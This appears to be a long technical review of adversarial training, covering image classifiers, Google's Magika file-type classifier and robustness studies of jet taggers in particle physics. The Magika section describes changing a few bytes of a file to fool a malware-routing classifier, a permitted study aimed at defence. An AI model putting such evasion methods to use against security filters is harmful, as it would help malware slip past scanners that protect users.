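Adversarial training helps with some corruptions. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier findings that adversarially trained networks are much more robust to high-frequency noise, which varies sharply from pixel to pixel. Such networks are also less sensitive to distorted textures and rely more on shape. The benefit is clearest for fine-grained changes, which is unsurprising because L∞ perturbations are also fine-grained.

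RobustAugMix combines adversarial training with an ordinary augmentation method, AugMix, which blends several randomly altered versions of each image. RobustAugMix adds adversarial examples and trains the network to give the same output for all versions. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) summarises earlier tests in which the method kept its clean accuracy and robustness to common noise but lost some adversarial accuracy.

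*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) measured how strongly different kinds of robustness correlate. The study fine-tuned 40 pre-trained networks on six small datasets with L∞ perturbations of 4/255, then tested them on clean images, adversarial perturbations under three norms, and common corruptions. Networks that ranked high on one test tended to rank high on the others, with an average rank correlation of about 0.8. On two datasets, the best network was over 80% accurate on every test. But all the networks had been through adversarial training, so the results don't show how accurate they would have been on corrupted images without it.

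Larger networks and more training data can also improve robustness without adversarial training. Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 image classifiers on corruptions, artistic renderings, masks and other visible changes. They measured how many of the images a network classified correctly were misclassified after a change. This share was 13.4 percentage points lower with a tenfold increase in the number of weights, and 3.2 points lower with a tenfold increase in training data. Larger networks were usually trained on more data, so these figures do not separate the two effects. The most robust network was DINOv2-G, which was trained without labels on carefully selected images. It was narrowly more robust than networks trained on about 155 times as much data.

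### Robust networks as starting points

People usually build an image classifier by transfer learning, which means adapting a network already trained on ImageNet to a smaller dataset. A more accurate ImageNet network is usually a better starting point, so adversarial training, which lowers accuracy, should produce a worse one.

Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, found the opposite. They adapted nominal and adversarially trained networks to 12 datasets in two ways: fixed-feature transfer, which trains only a new final layer, and full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. The figures below are clean accuracy on the new task, so they measure how useful the features are, not how robust the adapted network is.

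| New dataset | Fixed features, nominal | Fixed features, robust | Full fine-tuning, nominal | Full fine-tuning, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29% | 95.50% | 97.72% | 98.70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08% | 81.16% | 86.20% | 89.22% |
| Aircraft | 38.52% | 44.24% | 86.19% | 86.26% |
| Food | 65.73% | 69.32% | 88.61% | 89.10% |
| Flowers | 91.83% | 92.05% | 97.13% | 96.94% |
| Average of all 12 | 68.5% | 73.6% | 86.6% | 87.3% |

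With fixed features, the robust networks outperformed the nominal ones on all 12 datasets, by 5.2 points on average. More than half of that average gain comes from the two CIFAR datasets. With full fine-tuning, the average gain was only 0.75 points, presumably because updating every weight lets a nominal network replace features that do not suit the new task. Robust networks were also better starting points for locating and outlining objects in photographs.

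Salman and colleagues think adversarial training has two opposing effects on transfer. It improves the features but lowers ImageNet accuracy, and the best budget balances the two. Among networks trained with the same L2 budget of 3, those with higher ImageNet accuracy transferred better, as is also true of nominal networks. The best budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but around a tenth as large for the other datasets. They suggest that image resolution explains the difference. Enlarging a CIFAR image to ImageNet size turns each pixel into a block, which moves the classes further apart, so a larger budget does less harm. When they shrank the images in every dataset to CIFAR size and enlarged them again, the best budgets became much more similar.

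*A Guide to Robust Generalization* repeated the comparison with robustness as the goal. Networks with adversarial pre-training took the top three places when fine-tuning lasted only five epochs or changed only the last layer. After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the best of them ranked ninth out of 80 configurations, and a convolutional network with ordinary pre-training came first. Salman and colleagues' results follow the same pattern, with robust features mattering most when adaptation was limited. But the winner had pre-trained on a much larger version of ImageNet than the adversarially pre-trained networks, which may explain part of its lead.

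### AdvProp and separate normalisation

Xie and colleagues used adversarial examples to improve accuracy on the original task. Training only on adversarial examples lowered the clean ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B3, a mid-sized convolutional network, from 81.7% to 78.2%. Training on clean and adversarial images together generally lowers clean accuracy too, and Xie and colleagues suspected that the network's batch normalisation layers were to blame. These layers rescale each internal feature h:

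$$h' = \gamma\,\frac{h - \mu}{\sigma} + b$$

The mean μ and standard deviation σ come from the current batch, while γ and b are learned during training. Suppose a feature averages 0 on clean images and 2 on perturbed ones. In a batch with equal numbers of each, μ is 1, which matches neither average.

AdvProp gives the network two sets of normalisation layers, one for clean images and one for perturbed images. All other weights are shared, and training minimises the sum of the clean and adversarial losses. The layers for perturbed images are not needed after training, so AdvProp does not slow the finished classifier.

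AdvProp raised the clean accuracy of the large EfficientNet-B7 from 84.5% to 85.2%. The gain was at most 0.4 points for networks smaller than B4 and at least 0.6 points for larger ones. Larger networks overfit more easily, so this pattern fits the idea that adversarial examples act as a regulariser. Kurakin and colleagues had earlier found the opposite effect on ImageNet, where training on a mix of clean and adversarial examples lowered clean accuracy.

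Performance on unusual images improved more. B7's error score on ImageNet-C fell from 59.4 to 52.9. Its accuracy rose from 37.7% to 44.7% on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered but difficult photographs, and from 21.8% to 26.6% on images with their textures replaced. Adversarial examples can therefore help with natural change when training on them does not reduce clean accuracy. AdvProp does not aim for robust accuracy, and these results do not show that its networks resist attack.

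The gains require a lot of computation. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) cut AdvProp with five-step PGD to 15 epochs, so that it used about as much computation as ordinary training, and accuracy dropped sharply to 66.8%. The paper's own method keeps the separate normalisation but uses much less computation to generate adversarial examples. Medical researchers have also tried separate normalisation on X-rays.

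### A file-type classifier in production

Gmail checks attachments with malware scanners that specialise in particular file types. Google uses several tools to choose the scanner, including a neural network called Magika. Magika reads 1,536 bytes from the beginning, middle and end of a file and recognises 113 file types. If it mistakes a malicious PDF for something else, the file may never reach the PDF scanner. Google published the network's weights, so an attacker could compute its gradients.

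A byte cannot change by a small fraction, so Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, defined the perturbation budget as the number of bytes changed. Their attack uses the gradient to pick promising bytes, tries new values for them, keeps the most harmful change and repeats. Changing 13 bytes fooled Magika on 90% of files, even when the altered file still had to open and work. With Google's permission, they also altered a malicious PDF, removed its file extension and sent it through Gmail.

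They then looked for a defence that would let Google publish one model and use another, private one. Retraining from a different random start was not enough, because adversarial examples with ten changed bytes, made for a single substitute model, still worked 35% of the time. Attackers who trained more substitutes did better. Next they trained a private model on a mixture of clean files and adversarial examples with up to 5, 10 or 15 changed bytes.

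This helped against changes of a few bytes, but attacks almost always succeeded when they changed more bytes than were changed in the training examples. Considering only small changes is somewhat justified for photographs, because large changes may be visible or alter what the picture shows. But an attacker can rewrite hundreds of bytes in a comment inside a malware file without affecting what the file does.

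Adversarial training with a budget of 10 bytes lowered clean accuracy from 99% to 97%, which tripled the number of misidentified files. With a budget of 15 bytes, accuracy fell below 90%, and more than ten times as many files were misidentified. Even a small drop affects millions of the system's users. Attackers could also train their own substitute models the same way and use them to craft stronger examples. Nasr and colleagues therefore dropped adversarial training after this first test.

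The test was only a partial trial of the method because the researchers computed the adversarial examples against the fixed, published model rather than against the private model as it learned. The private model therefore never trained on its own weaknesses. Recomputing the examples during training might have given more protection within the budget, but it would not have solved the problem of attackers who exceed it.

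Google instead deployed a defence based on a secret key. Before classification, one round of the AES cipher scrambles each block of 16 bytes, and the private model learns to recognise file types from the scrambled data. An attacker without the key cannot reproduce the scrambling, so adversarial examples made on substitute models transfer poorly. Even after training 512 substitutes, an attacker needed to change about 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. More rounds of AES would scramble the data more thoroughly but sharply reduce accuracy. The defence does not protect against an attacker who has both the key and the private model, and replacing a stolen key means training the model again.

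## Simulation studies in particle physics

Particle physicists train classifiers on labelled simulated collisions and apply them to unlabelled recorded ones. They call the differences between simulated data and real measurements mismodelling. Although they have no attacker to defend against, physicists adopted adversarial attacks to estimate how much harm mismodelling could do, and adversarial training to reduce that harm.

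### Jets and the argument from mismodelling

Proton collisions at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva produce quarks and gluons. Each one produces a narrow spray of other particles, called a jet, before it can reach the detector. Jet tagging is the task of deciding what kind of particle started a jet. A bottom quark, for example, forms a particle that travels a short way before decaying, so some tracks in its jet do not point back to the collision. Tagging such jets helped physicists observe Higgs bosons decaying to bottom quarks.

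Early taggers used a few quantities chosen for physical reasons, such as the mass of the jet. Newer ones are more accurate and use hundreds of low-level measurements, including the momentum and direction of each particle. Simulations of so many quantities are hard to check. Physicists usually compare simulated and recorded distributions in a control region, a part of the data where they expect almost no events of the kind they are looking for. They mostly compare one quantity at a time, so a simulation can pass the check and still be wrong about how the quantities vary together, which is the information a neural network uses.

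Nachman and Shimmin (2019), in *AI Safety for High Energy Physics*, imagined a "demon" that alters each jet before the detector records it, to confuse the network as much as possible without being detected by the usual checks. This hypothetical demon represents the worst that an unnoticed simulation error could do. They trained two networks to distinguish jets produced by Z bosons from ordinary jets. One used the momentum and direction of up to 64 particles per jet and reached an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.88. The other used only four summary quantities and reached 0.79. The AUC is the probability that a random Z boson jet scores higher than a random ordinary jet, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

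They measured the damage by its effect on a search for new particles. If a search expects S signal events and a much larger number B of background events, the signal stands out by about S/√B standard deviations. A classifier that keeps a share k_S of the signal and k_B of the background multiplies this by

$$\frac{k_S}{\sqrt{k_B}}$$

For example, keeping half the signal and 4% of the background gives 0.5/√0.04 = 2.5. The low-level network reached about 2.5 at its best setting, and the network with four summary quantities reached about 1.5.

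Ten small FGSM steps, which together changed each measurement by about 1% at most, lowered both figures by about 30%. That attack altered only signal jets and ignored the control region. For a stricter test, Nachman and Shimmin trained a second network to alter both signal and background jets, with a penalty that kept it from changing the mass, momentum or classifier score of background jets. In the control region, the altered jets agreed with the simulation to within statistical error, yet the low-level network's sensitivity to a signal was about 25% lower than the simulation predicted, and the other classifier's was about 15% lower.

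If a network withstands such attacks, physicists can reasonably ignore simulation errors of the kind tested. If it fails, the result is only an upper bound, possibly a very loose one, on the harm from real errors. Even this bound is uncertain, because a better attack might do more damage. The attack also could not add particles to a jet or split one particle into two, although these processes are hard to simulate accurately.

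### Adversarial training of a jet tagger

In *Improving Robustness of Jet Tagging Algorithms with Adversarial Training*, Stein, Coubez and colleagues (2022) moved from attacking a jet tagger to training one to resist attacks. They used 11.5 million simulated jets labelled as bottom, charm or light (the lighter quarks and gluons). The network had five hidden layers and 184 inputs, some describing single tracks, up to six per jet, and others summarising the whole jet.

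Pixels all have the same scale, but these inputs do not, so the method needed several changes. Each input was standardised to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which makes a budget of 0.01 mean a hundredth of a standard deviation for every input. The attack left integers alone, such as the number of tracks, because a jet cannot have 7.01 tracks. It also skipped the placeholder values that stand for missing measurements. During testing, no input could change by more than a quarter of its original value. In the original units, the limit on the change to input i was therefore

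$$|\delta_i| \le \min\big(\varepsilon s_i,\; 0.25\,|x_i|\big)$$

where sᵢ is the input's standard deviation. At ε = 0.05, the largest budget in the main tests, the distributions moved by less than the 10 to 20% by which simulation and data typically disagree. One unrealistic feature remained. The summary inputs depend on the tracks, but the attack shifted each input separately, so an altered jet could have a summary that did not match its own tracks.

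With nominal training, the network separated bottom from light jets with an AUC of 0.946, and an FGSM attack at ε = 0.05 lowered this to 0.883. With the network set to mistake 1% of light jets for bottom jets, the share of bottom jets it found fell from 73% to 60%. The network also became more vulnerable as training went on. Nachman and Shimmin had seen the same pattern, and found that their attack had almost no effect on their low-level network if they stopped training it early, when it matched the accuracy of the four-quantity network.

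For adversarial training, Stein and colleagues used the current weights to compute new FGSM perturbations at ε = 0.01 for every batch, and trained the network only on perturbed jets. They then attacked each trained network separately.

| Measure | Nominal training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean AUC, bottom against light | 0.946 | 0.946 |
| Clean AUC, charm against light | 0.759 | 0.757 |
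| Loss under attack, charm against light | 21% | 8.2% |

If the percentages are relative changes in AUC, the attack left the nominal network at about 0.60 and the adversarially trained one at about 0.69. Adversarial training barely reduced performance on unperturbed data, whereas on photographs the reduction is larger. A likely reason is that training used only small perturbations. On CIFAR-10, a change of 8/255 is roughly an eighth of a pixel's standard deviation, about twelve times the limit used here.

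The main weakness of the experiment is that it used a one-step attack in both training and testing. Image classifiers trained this way have learned to make one-step attacks fail without becoming robust. Stein and colleagues looked for label leaking and found none, but a network can mask its gradients without label leaking.

They also examined which way the attack pushed the inputs. One input measures how far a track passes from the collision point, with a sign that tends to be positive for bottom jets. Against the nominal network, the attack moved light jets towards positive values and bottom jets towards negative ones, reversing the real difference. Against the adversarially trained network, it moved jets of every kind in both directions about equally, almost at random. They attributed this to a flat loss around each jet, which gives the attack no clear direction in which to push the inputs.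 Masked gradients could produce the same pattern. An attack with many steps would help to distinguish the two explanations, but they left such attacks to later work.

Stein (2023), in *Improving robustness of jet tagging algorithms with adversarial training*, a follow-up to the joint paper, varied one random jet's momentum and angle to the beam over a 500 by 500 grid and computed the loss at each point. The adversarially trained network's loss barely changed with the angle, while the nominal network's loss changed with both quantities but was lower overall. The grid reached half a standard deviation in each direction, fifty times the training budget, so a flat loss over that range counts against gradient masking. But the grid covers only two of 184 inputs for a single jet. The training had also weighted the jets so that momentum and angle had the same distribution in every class, which means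 a good classifier should react little to either alone.

In the follow-up, Stein also addresses the objection that a worst case is unphysical. Neither nature nor a simulation program depends on the network, so real errors would not all point in the direction that harms it most. Stein accepts this and cites further tests that shifted all inputs up, shifted them all down, or added random noise. In each test, the adversarially trained network did better than the nominal one on the distorted jets. These results are useful support because a shift in one direction resembles a badly calibrated detector much more closely than FGSM does, but the follow-up gives no figures for them. Stein also suggests replacing FGSM with its L2 version, which makes larger changes to inputs with steeper slopes.

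### Attacks that respect measurement uncertainty

Later attacks tried to stay closer to errors that could really occur. Flek, Janik and colleagues (2025), in *MiniFool*, gave every input its own measurement uncertainty σᵢ and made the attack pay for each shift in those units. For each event, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{x_i - x_i'}{s\,\sigma_i}\right)^2 + \big(f(x') - g\big)^2$$

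Here N is the number of inputs, f is the probability that the network assigns to its original answer, g is the target for that probability (usually 0), and s scales all the uncertainties. The loss is at most 1 when the event is left unchanged, so the best solution never shifts the inputs by more than sσᵢ in root mean square. If changing the answer would take larger shifts, the answer stays the same.

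The value of s at which an answer flips measures how secure the answer is. *MiniFool* applied this measure to data from IceCube, a neutrino detector in the ice at the South Pole. In 2024, IceCube reported seven candidates for tau neutrinos from space, with an expected background of 0.5 events. One candidate changed class within the nominal uncertainty of 10% per pixel. The other six changed only with about ten times as much, which the detector's known precision rules out. In simulations, events that the network had misclassified usually flipped as easily as the candidate that changed within 10%, so that candidate is the most likely of the seven to be background.

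The same attack lowered the AUC of DeepJet, a tagger with more than 600 inputs, from 0.932 to 0.887 at s = 0.0003 in a test on one million simulated jets. At s = 1 the AUC levelled off at 0.752. These values of s have no physical meaning, because the true uncertainties of so many inputs are hard to determine and Flek and colleagues gave every input the same nominal uncertainty. The AUC probably levelled off because the search was weak, with only ten steps per jet. An attack that reversed most of the tagger's answers would push the AUC well below 0.5. Flek and colleagues did not retrain DeepJet on the perturbed jets, since the attack can take seconds per event.

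A second approach limits how much the dataset as a whole changes. *Enforcing Fundamental Relations via Adversarial Attacks on Input Parameter Correlations* (Flek, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that replaces some of an event's inputs with random values, each drawn from that input's overall distribution. This is repeated up to 100 times until the network's answer changes, and it needs no gradients. The distribution of each input hardly changes, but the correlations between shuffled inputs shrink towards zero. Physical laws such as energy conservation show up as correlations, so the hope is that a network trained on such events, with their original labels, will rely on those laws. This reasoning works best when few inputs change, because if all of them are replaced, nothing of the original event is left to justify its label.

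*CONSERVAttack* goes further and tries to preserve the correlations as well. Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026), in *Shapes are not enough*, built it around the checks that physicists perform in control regions. For each input, the sign of the gradient sets the direction of the change. The attack then tries several step lengths and takes the one with the lowest value of

$$\alpha D_{\text{JS}} + \beta \Delta_F$$

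D_JS measures how much the input's distribution has changed and is zero if it has not. Δ_F is the relative change in the table of correlations between inputs, and α and β are weights. The formula does not limit how far a single event may move. For example, if two events exchanged their values for one input, that input's distribution would stay the same.

The attack's average fooling ratio, the fraction of events whose predicted class it changed, was 0.89 on a public dataset of simulated Higgs events with 30 inputs and 0.675 on a jet-tagging task with 87 inputs. A variant for the Higgs data preserved distributions and correlations only in a control region and could change other events freely, as an error confined to the signal region might. It changed the predicted class of nearly all events outside the control region and almost 80% of events overall.

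Such changes might still be noticed. Bechtle and colleagues had no fixed threshold for D_JS and Δ_F and judged the agreement by eye. For the jets, Δ_F averaged 0.182, so a typical correlation coefficient moved by at least 0.02. With 10,000 events, the statistical error on such a coefficient is about 0.01, so a careful comparison of correlations might reveal the change.

A high fooling ratio may also overstate how flawed the network is. In a toy example with two inputs, signal events formed a disc and background events formed a ring around it. The attack moved background events into the disc, where the network classified them as signal. Any good classifier would do the same, since an event in the disc is far more likely to be signal.

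In *Uncovering Hidden Systematics in Neural Network Models for High Energy Physics*, Flek, Jungs and colleagues (2026) instead limited how much each event could change. Their attack is a form of PGD with 15 or 20 steps. In the collision and jet-tagging tasks, they assumed an uncertainty of 2% for momenta and 0.1% for angles, and no input could move by more than three times its uncertainty. They also penalized shifts that all went in the same direction and visible changes in the distributions.

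They tested three networks: a small one that separates top-quark pairs from W-boson pairs, a graph network that separates quark from gluon jets, and a transformer that classifies events by whether they are missing more than 60 GeV of energy (a sign of an unseen particle such as a neutrino). The table gives AUCs for nominal training and training on a mixture of clean and perturbed events.

| Task | Nominal, clean | Nominal, perturbed | Mixed, clean | Mixed, perturbed |
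|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top pairs or W pairs | 0.842 | 0.815 | 0.840 | 0.846 |
| Quark or gluon jet | 0.704 | 0.692 | 0.716 | 0.714 |
| Missing energy | 0.668 | 0.658 | 0.660 | 0.666 |

The attack changed only 2 to 3% of answers, mostly for events near the decision boundary. Its perturbations are much harder to detect than those of *CONSERVAttack*. When Flek and colleagues trained another network to tell perturbed top-quark events from clean ones, it reached an AUC of 0.495, no better than guessing. The difference between 89% and 3% comes largely from the changes each attack permits, and the smaller figure is the better guide to errors within known measurement uncertainty.

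Flek and colleagues also compared the networks with simple selection rules, such as requiring a jet with a momentum above 60 GeV, and found that the perturbations barely affected the rules. This comparison favours the rules, because the perturbations were designed to fool the networks. An attack designed for the 60 GeV rule would push jets from 59 to 61 GeV, a change well within the permitted 6%. Nachman and Shimmin's comparison was fairer because they trained a separate attack for each network.

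The smallest of the three networks lost the most, which seems to conflict with the earlier finding that better-performing taggers are more fragile. Flek and colleagues suggest that a network with only 12 inputs depends heavily on a few of them, while the larger networks base their decisions on many tracks. The tasks, inputs and datasets also differed, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of network size.

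### Tests of the retrained networks

Training on perturbed events reduced the damage in every study that tried it, but no study combined a multi-step attack with new perturbations computed against the retrained network.

| Study | Steps in test attack | New attack on retrained network | Result without and with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stein and colleagues | 1 | Yes | Loss of 21% and 8.2% |
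| Bechtle and colleagues | 10 | No | Fooling ratio of 0.70 and 0.15–0.20 |
| Flek and colleagues | 20 | No | Perturbed AUC of 0.815 and 0.846 |

Bechtle and colleagues trained ten networks of the same design from different random starts and attacked each one. They then retrained each network on clean and perturbed events, adding a new set of perturbed events in each of ten rounds. In every round they attacked the original network, not the retrained one, so the method is closer to adding fixed adversarial examples than to adversarial training in the strict sense. They tested each retrained network on the perturbed events made for the ten original networks. The fooling ratio fell from about 0.70 to 0.20 on average over the rounds, or 0.15 with the best round for each network. The 0.15 figure is slightly too low if they chose the best round by its result on the same test.

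They call this a grey-box test, because the attack never used the retrained weights. They had first tried white-box attacks, but found it very hard to build networks that are robust to them. They also argue that the grey-box test is more realistic, since a simulation has no access to the weights of a network that will later analyse it. That argument is fair for estimating a plausible error, but they also want an upper bound on the uncertainty, which requires an attack that targets the retrained network's own weak points. The grey-box fooling ratio of 0.15 doesn't show how often such an attack could fool the retrained network.

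The same reservation applies to the mixed training in *Uncovering Hidden Systematics*. The perturbed test events were made to attack the nominally trained network, and the retrained network had learned from events made in the same way. Its AUC recovered fully, to 0.846, but its decision boundary had moved and may have had new weak points nearby. The AUC was slightly higher on perturbed events than on clean ones, which can be a sign of label leaking, though the difference was no larger than its error.

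Bechtle and colleagues also tried a detector, a second network that learns to recognise perturbed events so that physicists can discard them. On the Higgs data, it lowered the fooling ratio to between 0.05 and 0.08, further than retraining did. The toy example shows how the correction works. The attack fooled the classifier on 35.4% of events and the detector caught 56.8% of perturbed events, which leaves

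$$0.354 \times (1 - 0.568) = 0.153$$

The detector also rejected 21% of the clean events in that example, so it can discard real data. It did better with the 30 inputs of the Higgs task, where perturbed events stood out more clearly.

The attack was not designed to evade the detector, and on images adaptive attacks have often defeated such defences. Bechtle and colleagues tried one harder version, which also preserved non-linear relations between inputs. It fooled the classifier less often, and the detector recognised its events about as well as before, but this test used only 1,000 perturbed events. Such a detector is also unlikely to help against the perturbations in *Uncovering Hidden Systematics*, because a trained network could not tell those perturbed events from clean ones.

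Physicists could use the remaining fooling ratio to decide whether a result needs a larger error bar. Bechtle and colleagues propose adding nothing if the ratio is within the known physical uncertainties and the detector flags similar shares of simulated and recorded events. Otherwise, they propose looking for a cause and adding an uncertainty if physicists find none. Flek and colleagues interpret their own figures more cautiously, as the range of effects possible under the assumed uncertainties and not as evidence of an actual bias.

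### Adversarial examples for small datasets

Perturbed events can also serve as extra training data, as in the first experiments on handwritten digits. Bechtle and colleagues cut the Higgs training set from about 150,000 events to 5,000, attacked a network trained on the smaller set, and added the perturbed events to that set. A new network trained on the enlarged set had a higher AUC on unperturbed events in all ten runs, by about one percentage point on average. They also report an improvement on the jet task, with the original training set cut from about 280,000 events to 70,000.

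The quark–gluon results in the table above fit this pattern. Mixed training raised the clean AUC from 0.704 to 0.716 on that dataset, which had only 50,000 jets. The transformer trained on three times as many events, and its clean AUC fell by 0.008. Neither study compared adversarial perturbations with random ones of the same size, so some of the gain may come from having more varied examples. For the shuffle attack, Flek and colleagues compared their method with two established generators of synthetic tabular data and found it competitive.

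The benefit may be of limited use at a collider, where physicists can often simulate more events. Bechtle and colleagues had to shrink their datasets artificially to see it, but they expect larger gains on complex tasks that need far more training data.

### Differences between simulation programs

Physicists can study realistic simulation errors more directly by comparing simulation programs. Several programs simulate how quarks and gluons turn into jets, and their results differ. In *Performance versus Resilience in Modern Quark-Gluon Tagging*, Butter, Dillon and colleagues (2022) trained taggers on jets from two of these programs, Pythia and Herwig, and tested each tagger on both.

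| | Trained on Pythia | Trained on Herwig |
|---|---|---|
| Tested on Pythia | 0.900 | 0.886 |
| Tested on Herwig | 0.804 | 0.833 |

A tagger trained on Pythia loses 0.096 in AUC when it is tested on Herwig jets. Most of that loss occurs because Herwig's quark and gluon jets are more alike, so even a tagger trained on Herwig reaches only 0.833 on them. Training on Pythia instead of Herwig accounts for the other 0.029, which is the most that more robust training could recover. The rest of the loss would still matter in an analysis, since physicists who trusted Pythia would overestimate how well their tagger works.

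Pythia and Herwig differ mostly in the number of particles in a gluon jet, which peaks at about 45 in Pythia and 40 in Herwig. The early attacks could not produce this difference, because Nachman and Shimmin's attack could not add particles and the one used by Stein and colleagues left integers unchanged. Robustness to those attacks is therefore weak evidence of robustness to the best-known difference between simulations.

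Letting an attack change the number of particles would create another problem, because that number is also the best single clue for telling quarks from gluons. Butter and colleagues make a similar point about a different method, which uses a second network to train the tagger to ignore whatever the simulations disagree on and would here remove much of its ability to make that distinction. They doubt that adversarial approaches can cover the full theoretical uncertainty, and prefer to train on a range of mixtures between the two programs. Stein largely concedes that adversarial methods can hardly handle differences between generators, and instead targets errors that a smoother, better-regularised network can withstand.

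Gambhir, LeBlanc and Zhou (2025), in *The Pareto frontier of resilient jet tagging*, measured how such differences affect a physical result. Across many designs trained on Pythia, the more accurate taggers generally lost more of their AUC on Herwig jets. Gambhir et al. then used a large and a small network to estimate the share of quark jets in a Herwig sample, and corrected both estimates with further networks trained to tell the two programs apart.

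| True share of quark jets | Network | Estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Large | 29.6% | 52.9% ± 0.6 |
| 50% | Small | 33.6% | 47.8% ± 1.7 |
| 25% | Large | 12.5% | 30.5% ± 0.6 |
| 25% | Small | 15.7% | 26.8% ± 1.3 |

Gambhir and colleagues conclude that the large network remains biased after correction but the small one does not. At a true share of 50%, the two corrected estimates are almost equally far off, and the small network counts as unbiased mainly because its error bar is wider. At 25%, the small network is more accurate, with an error of 1.8 percentage points compared with 5.5 for the large one. Gambhir and colleagues also trained small networks to copy a large one, aiming to make them both accurate and resilient. This improved many of the small networks, but none beat the best existing trade-off between accuracy and resilience.

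They did not try adversarial training, and the studies that did retrain a classifier tested it on simulated events from the same source as the training data. The quark and gluon jets from both Pythia and Herwig are public, so researchers could train a tagger adversarially on the Pythia jets and measure how much of the 0.029 it recovers on the Herwig jets.

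## Recorded collision data and use at CMS

Recorded jets have no labels, so physicists cannot count how many a tagger classifies correctly. They can compare the tagger's scores on recorded and simulated events, and estimate how often it accepts one kind of jet from a sample that consists mostly of that kind. ATLAS and CMS, the two general-purpose experiments at the LHC, check their taggers in both ways. Physicists need such checks to learn whether adversarial training reduces the effect of real simulation errors.

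### Control regions and scale factors

Physicists select a sample of one kind of jet by looking at the other particles in the event. According to *Run 3 performance and advances in heavy-flavor jet tagging in CMS* (Sarkar, 2024), CMS gets bottom jets from decays of top-quark pairs, charm jets from events with a W boson, and light jets from events with a Z boson. These samples serve as control regions for the tagger. The selection must not use the tagger under test, because the sample would then favour jets that the tagger already identifies correctly.

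Physicists then choose a threshold on the tagger's score and measure the share of jets above it, once in recorded events and once in simulated ones. The ratio is called a scale factor:

$$\text{SF}_f = \frac{e_f^{\,\text{data}}}{e_f^{\,\text{sim}}}$$

Here e_f is the share of jets of flavour f (bottom, charm or light) that score above the threshold. If a bottom-jet tagger accepts 80% of simulated bottom jets but only 76% of recorded ones, the scale factor is 0.95, and each accepted bottom jet in the simulation counts as 0.95 of a jet. For light jets, e_f is the rate of mistakes, so a scale factor above one means the tagger wrongly accepts a larger share of recorded light jets than of simulated ones.

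At ATLAS, scale factors for bottom jets are usually within 5% of 1, but corrections can reach 20% for charm jets and 50% for light jets, according to *A continuous calibration of the ATLAS flavour-tagging classifiers via optimal transportation maps* (2025). For one tagger, *Calibration of the light-flavour jet mistagging efficiency of the b-tagging algorithms* (2023) found light-jet factors typically 10 to 20% above 1, with uncertainties of 11 to 23%. A single threshold uses little of the information in the score, so some calibrations cover more of the score's range. *Measurement of the b-jet identification efficiency in dileptonic tt̄ events* (2026) derives a separate factor for each of several score ranges, and the 2025 ATLAS method shifts the scores of simulated jets until their distribution matches the one in recorded data.

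A scale factor corrects the simulation without changing the tagger. Its uncertainty carries over to every measurement that uses the tagger and is often among the largest uncertainties in the final result (Greif, 2026, *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section*). A scale factor of 0.90 does little harm if physicists know it precisely. Adversarial training would therefore be most useful if it reduced the uncertainty in scale factors or improved the tagger's performance on recorded jets.

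### Two comparisons after FGSM training

In 2022, CMS compared nominal and adversarial versions of DeepJet on recorded data. *HHH Whitepaper* (Abouabid, Arhrib and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on the production of three Higgs bosons, describes the test. The perturbations were FGSM steps with ε = 0.01, much as in the simulated-jet study by Stein and colleagues, and changed no input by more than 20% of its original value. The recorded events contained two well-isolated muons of opposite charge whose combined mass was close to that of the Z boson, so most of the accompanying jets were light.

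With nominal training, the ratio of recorded to simulated jets oscillated across the range of scores. Agreement between data and simulation was better with adversarial training. Abouabid and colleagues describe the two versions as similarly accurate on clean simulated jets, but De Moor (2024) reports in *Deep Learning for Jet Algorithm*, a thesis on CMS taggers, that FGSM training made DeepJet less accurate. This difference matters because lower accuracy can itself improve a tagger's agreement with data.

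Suppose that 5% of the jets in a simulated sample are bottom jets but the true share is 6%. A perfect tagger gives every bottom jet the top score, so the ratio of data to simulation at that score is 6/5, or 1.2. A useless tagger that gives every jet the same score has a ratio of exactly 1, which hides the error in the sample's composition. Agreement between the score distributions in data and simulation is therefore good evidence only when the taggers being compared are about equally accurate. Scale factors are less affected by this problem because they are based on separate efficiency estimates for each flavour.

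Stein (2023), in *A modern framework for jet tagger development*, made a similar comparison with a newer network, the Particle Transformer, which relates every particle in a jet to every other. The versions with nominal and FGSM training had about the same AUC on simulated jets, which removes part of the difficulty in the DeepJet comparison. Stein ran both on data that CMS recorded in 2017, in events with a Z boson and additional jets, and compared three scores: bottom against light, charm against bottom, and charm against light.

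Adversarial training improved the agreement "by a large margin" on all three. According to Stein, an error band wide enough to cover the nominal tagger's disagreement would also cover nearly all of the adversarial tagger's, but not the reverse. The exceptions were a few bins at very low charm-against-light scores, which contained few jets. The plots include no overall measure of agreement, and Stein does not report repeating the training from other random starts, so it is unclear how much of the difference would recur.

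The error bars include only statistical uncertainty. Stein left out systematic uncertainties, such as those in the theory behind the simulation or the calibration of the detector, arguing that they would change the selected events in the same way for both taggers. That is reasonable for corrections that only reweight events. But an error in measured momentum changes the tagger's inputs, and the two networks may respond to it differently. Without the systematic uncertainties, one also cannot tell whether the nominal tagger's disagreement was larger than physicists already allow for.

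### The normed gradient methods

FGSM changes every input by the same amount, which suits pixels better than the varied measurements of a jet. De Moor also found that a Particle Transformer trained with FGSM resisted FGSM but not other attacks, as in catastrophic overfitting, and lost accuracy on clean jets. Changing ε and the learning rate did not help. Stein's FGSM-trained transformer had kept its accuracy, so the failure probably depends on details of the training.

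Stein had proposed an alternative, the normed gradient method (NGM), which De Moor later simplified to the rectified normed gradient method (R-NGM). Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the inputs. De Moor gives the update rules as

$$\text{NGM:}\;\; x_i' = x_i + \varepsilon\, s_i\,\frac{g_i}{\|g\|_2} \qquad\qquad \text{R-NGM:}\;\; x_i' = x_i + \varepsilon\,\frac{g_i}{\|g\|_2}$$
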